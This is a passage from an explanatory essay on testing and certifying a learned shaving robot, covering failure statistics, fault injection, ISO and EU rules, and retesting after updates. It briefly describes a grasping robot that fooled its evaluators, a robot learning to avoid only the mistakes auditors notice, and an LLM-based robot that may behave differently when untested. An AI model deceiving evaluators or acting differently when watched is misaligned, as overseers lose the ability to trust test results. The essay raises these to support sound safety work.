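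For a shaving robot, the sheet might give 100% for cheeks and 96% for necks, and a barber would then finish the neck by hand. But a percentage doesn't show how severe the failures are. If each stroke counts as one stretch, a shave with 199 good strokes and one that gashes the throat scores 99.5%. The sheet should therefore also report the worst injury and the smallest height recorded.

Bharadhwaj would also have the auditors take part in training, replacing the reward whenever they reject a stretch of the robot's behaviour. This could catch faults early, but it makes the auditors' later approval weaker evidence that the robot is safe. A robot trained until certain people stop objecting may have learned to avoid only the mistakes they notice, as the grasping robot did when it fooled its evaluators. Other people should therefore carry out the final test, on faces the robot has not practised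 on. Bharadhwaj presents the scheme as a starting point and accepts that nobody can supervise training for hours or days.

The tests also need to include rare events. Suppose the skin moves as before, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, but on one stroke in 1,000 the man swallows and his skin moves another 0.5 mm toward the blade. The swallows raise the overall standard deviation only from 0.100 to 0.101 mm. With the blade at a height of 0.41 mm, an engineer who fitted a normal distribution to the recorded movements would predict a cut in about one shave in 170, when the true rate is about one in six.

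Testers can make such events common instead of waiting for them. A dummy that swallows 20 times per shave will swallow 2,000 times in 100 shaves, as many times as a man would in 10,000 shaves. Testers should first compare the dummy's throat movements with recordings of people.

They can create sensor faults in the same way, for example by covering the camera, delaying its images, adding 0.3 mm to the height reading or making the force reading drift by 3 N. After each fault, the blade should lift before it touches the skin. Some faults should occur during a swallow, because a robot that handles each safely may still fail when they happen together.

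Finally, the test faces should include the ones most likely to cause trouble, such as those with loose skin, scars, moles or acne, and the faces of people who can't keep still. Testers should report the results for each of these groups separately.

### How much a clean record proves

If the chance of a cut is p, the chance of n shaves in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the shaves are independent. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. It is approximately

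3/n

| Shaves without a cut | Upper bound on the risk | Time at 20 shaves a day |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.83%, or 1 in 120 | 18 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | just over 4 years |

The first row proves little, because the robot that cuts one customer in 215 has a 19% chance of completing 360 shaves without a cut.

Repeated tests on the same people prove even less. *ContactRL*'s 360 gentle handovers involved only 12 people. If the danger depends mainly on the person, the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 360, and the robot could still be dangerous for up to 22% of people. A large test can also prove little about a small group within it. If only 300 of 30,000 clean shaves were on men with a tremor, the upper bound on the risk for those men is 1%.

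One cut during the test raises the number of shaves needed to show a risk below one in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. Engineers might instead change the policy and start again, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A policy with a true risk of exactly one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-shave test. If the engineers test ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, so they should report the failed tests too.

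These calculations also assume that the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but a robot that runs on a large language model might not. Knox quotes a warning that "both safety and validity cannot be ensured when testing sufficiently capable" agents that plan over the long term, so even 30,000 clean shaves would not show that such a robot is safe.

### Standards and law

The main international standards for robot safety come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and only one, ISO 13482, plausibly covers a shaving robot. It applies to robots that provide services to people outside industry, and its 2014 edition excludes industrial robots and medical devices (ISO, 2014). A robot sold to barbershops would probably not be a medical device, but one sold as an aid for people with paralysis, such as Henry Evans, might be, and the standard would then not apply.

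ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and explicitly cover professional as well as personal use. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek, a testing company, already calls it a 2026 standard on its webinar page *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so publication must be close if it has not already happened.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on hazards from a robot's shape, physical contact with people, force control and autonomous decisions, but no separate clause on blades or machine learning. It defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the definition alone sets no limit in newtons on the force a robot may apply.

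In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the revision has no limits, testing methods or means of enforcement that could deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does have annexes with example tests for braking distance and for robots that use lifts, but neither would help test a razor. Test methods for the 2014 edition are in a separate technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1.

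For a robot with a razor, the lack of a suitable test is probably a bigger problem than the lack of a universal force limit, because the safe force depends so much on the tool. A standard test could use artificial skin that moves and records cuts, so buyers could compare robots with different tools.

The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, sets contact limits but excludes robots like the shaving robot. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the new edition as the first major revision since 2011. According to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, the second part limits force and pressure, and the pressure limits are particularly important for sharp-edged tools. The first part (ISO, 2025) excludes service robots and consumer products to which the public has access. The second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part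 2* (ISO, 2025), has similar exclusions and also excludes healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments.

The 65 N limit for the face comes from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). ISO confirmed the specification in 2022, but it too covers only industrial robots. Its contact limits are in an annex labelled "informative", so they are guidance rather than requirements. A manufacturer could still use them to test the blunt parts of a shaving robot, such as the elbow, but not the blade.

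A humanoid barber that balances on two legs could also fall onto the customer when an emergency stop cuts its power, whereas a robot arm on a fixed base would stay upright. ISO is working on a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it would not cover a barbershop.

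Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She also described a new working group on datasets, which she expects to discuss what data is needed to make AI-based humanoids safe and reliable. The group's work is more relevant to learned behaviour than any of the force limits, but it has only just begun.

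Franklin pointed out that standards are not law, although companies have to follow them if customers or regulators demand certification. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, EU 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, according to the industry website Humanoid Intel. The site says that robots with AI-based safety functions will need a new conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements. An annex to the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 explains how the standard relates to those requirements.

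If that summary of the regulation is right, the shaving robot's design could affect how it is assessed. A learned program that decides when to withdraw the blade clearly performs a safety function, but a learned policy may not if it only proposes strokes and a fixed filter enforces the height limit. Manufacturers would then have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learning out of the part that protects the customer.

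None of this sets a limit for a razor on a face. The 2024 draft calls for a risk assessment where its own measures are not enough, so the manufacturer would have to choose a minimum safe height, explain the choice and show that the machine keeps to it.

### Dividing the proof between the parts

A designer can use proofs, without testing, to answer some questions about the reward for every possible face, such as whether a cut always scores worse than no shave, at what risk of a cut shaving stops being worthwhile, and whether the shaping preserves the best policy. These proofs do not show that training found the best policy or that the height sensor reads correctly.

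A physical guard such as a foil works the same way whatever the reward, and engineers can test it directly. They can measure its thickness, press it against soft material to see how far skin would bulge through the holes, and wear it out deliberately to learn when to replace it. A close or comfortable shave still depends on the reward and the policy.

Testing the parts separately can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous command in at most one shave in 100, and the filter misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000. If the failures are independent and a shave rarely has more than one dangerous command, a cut occurs in at most about one shave in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 300,000 shaves without a cut. If the parts are tested separately, the policy has to complete about 300 shaves, which can be on a dummy, without giving a dangerous command,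 and the filter has to stop all of 3,000 dangerous commands on a test bench. The combined result is slightly less certain, because either bound could be wrong.

The saving depends on the policy and the filter failing independently. If they use the same height sensor, one bad reading can make the policy aim too low and prevent the filter from detecting the error. A sensor that fails this way once in 2,000 shaves could cause 50 times as many cuts as the calculation allows. A second sensor of a different kind, or a foil that needs no sensor, would make independence a much more reasonable assumption.

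### Testing again after further learning

Evidence from testing a policy applies only to the version tested. If the robot learns from its customers and changes its policy, the 30,000 earlier shaves are evidence about a policy it no longer uses. If it updates after every shave, each version performs only one shave, so no version builds up a record. Only limits outside the policy can then support a claim that the robot is safe.

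It is more practical to collect data for several months, train a new version away from customers and test it before release. Engineers can start by giving the old and new versions the same recorded sensor readings and comparing their commands. If the new version aims lower on the neck, they know to examine that change first. But a recording can't show how a man would react to a different stroke, so the new version also has to repeat the tests on moving dummies and with faulty sensors.

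How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what has changed. The bench tests of the filter remain valid if the filter, motors and sensors are the same and the tests covered the commands the new policy gives. A change to the reward means repeating the paper checks, including the risk test. A new blade or camera can invalidate the machine tests even if the policy has not changed.

Someone also has to watch the robot after release. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on a new American standard for what users of industrial mobile robots must do in daily operation. The standard is for factories, but a barbershop would need similar rules, such as inspecting the foil every morning and taking the robot out of use after any unexplained cut.

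Self-driving cars show why a single safety metric is not enough. California requires companies to report collisions and how often the car's automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious driver who intervenes often increases the number of takeovers but may reduce collisions. Similarly, a shaving robot that starts withdrawing its blade more often may have a worse policy or a more careful filter. The barbershop should record withdrawals, cuts and the version of the policy in use, and ask customers the next day about any cuts the sensors missed.
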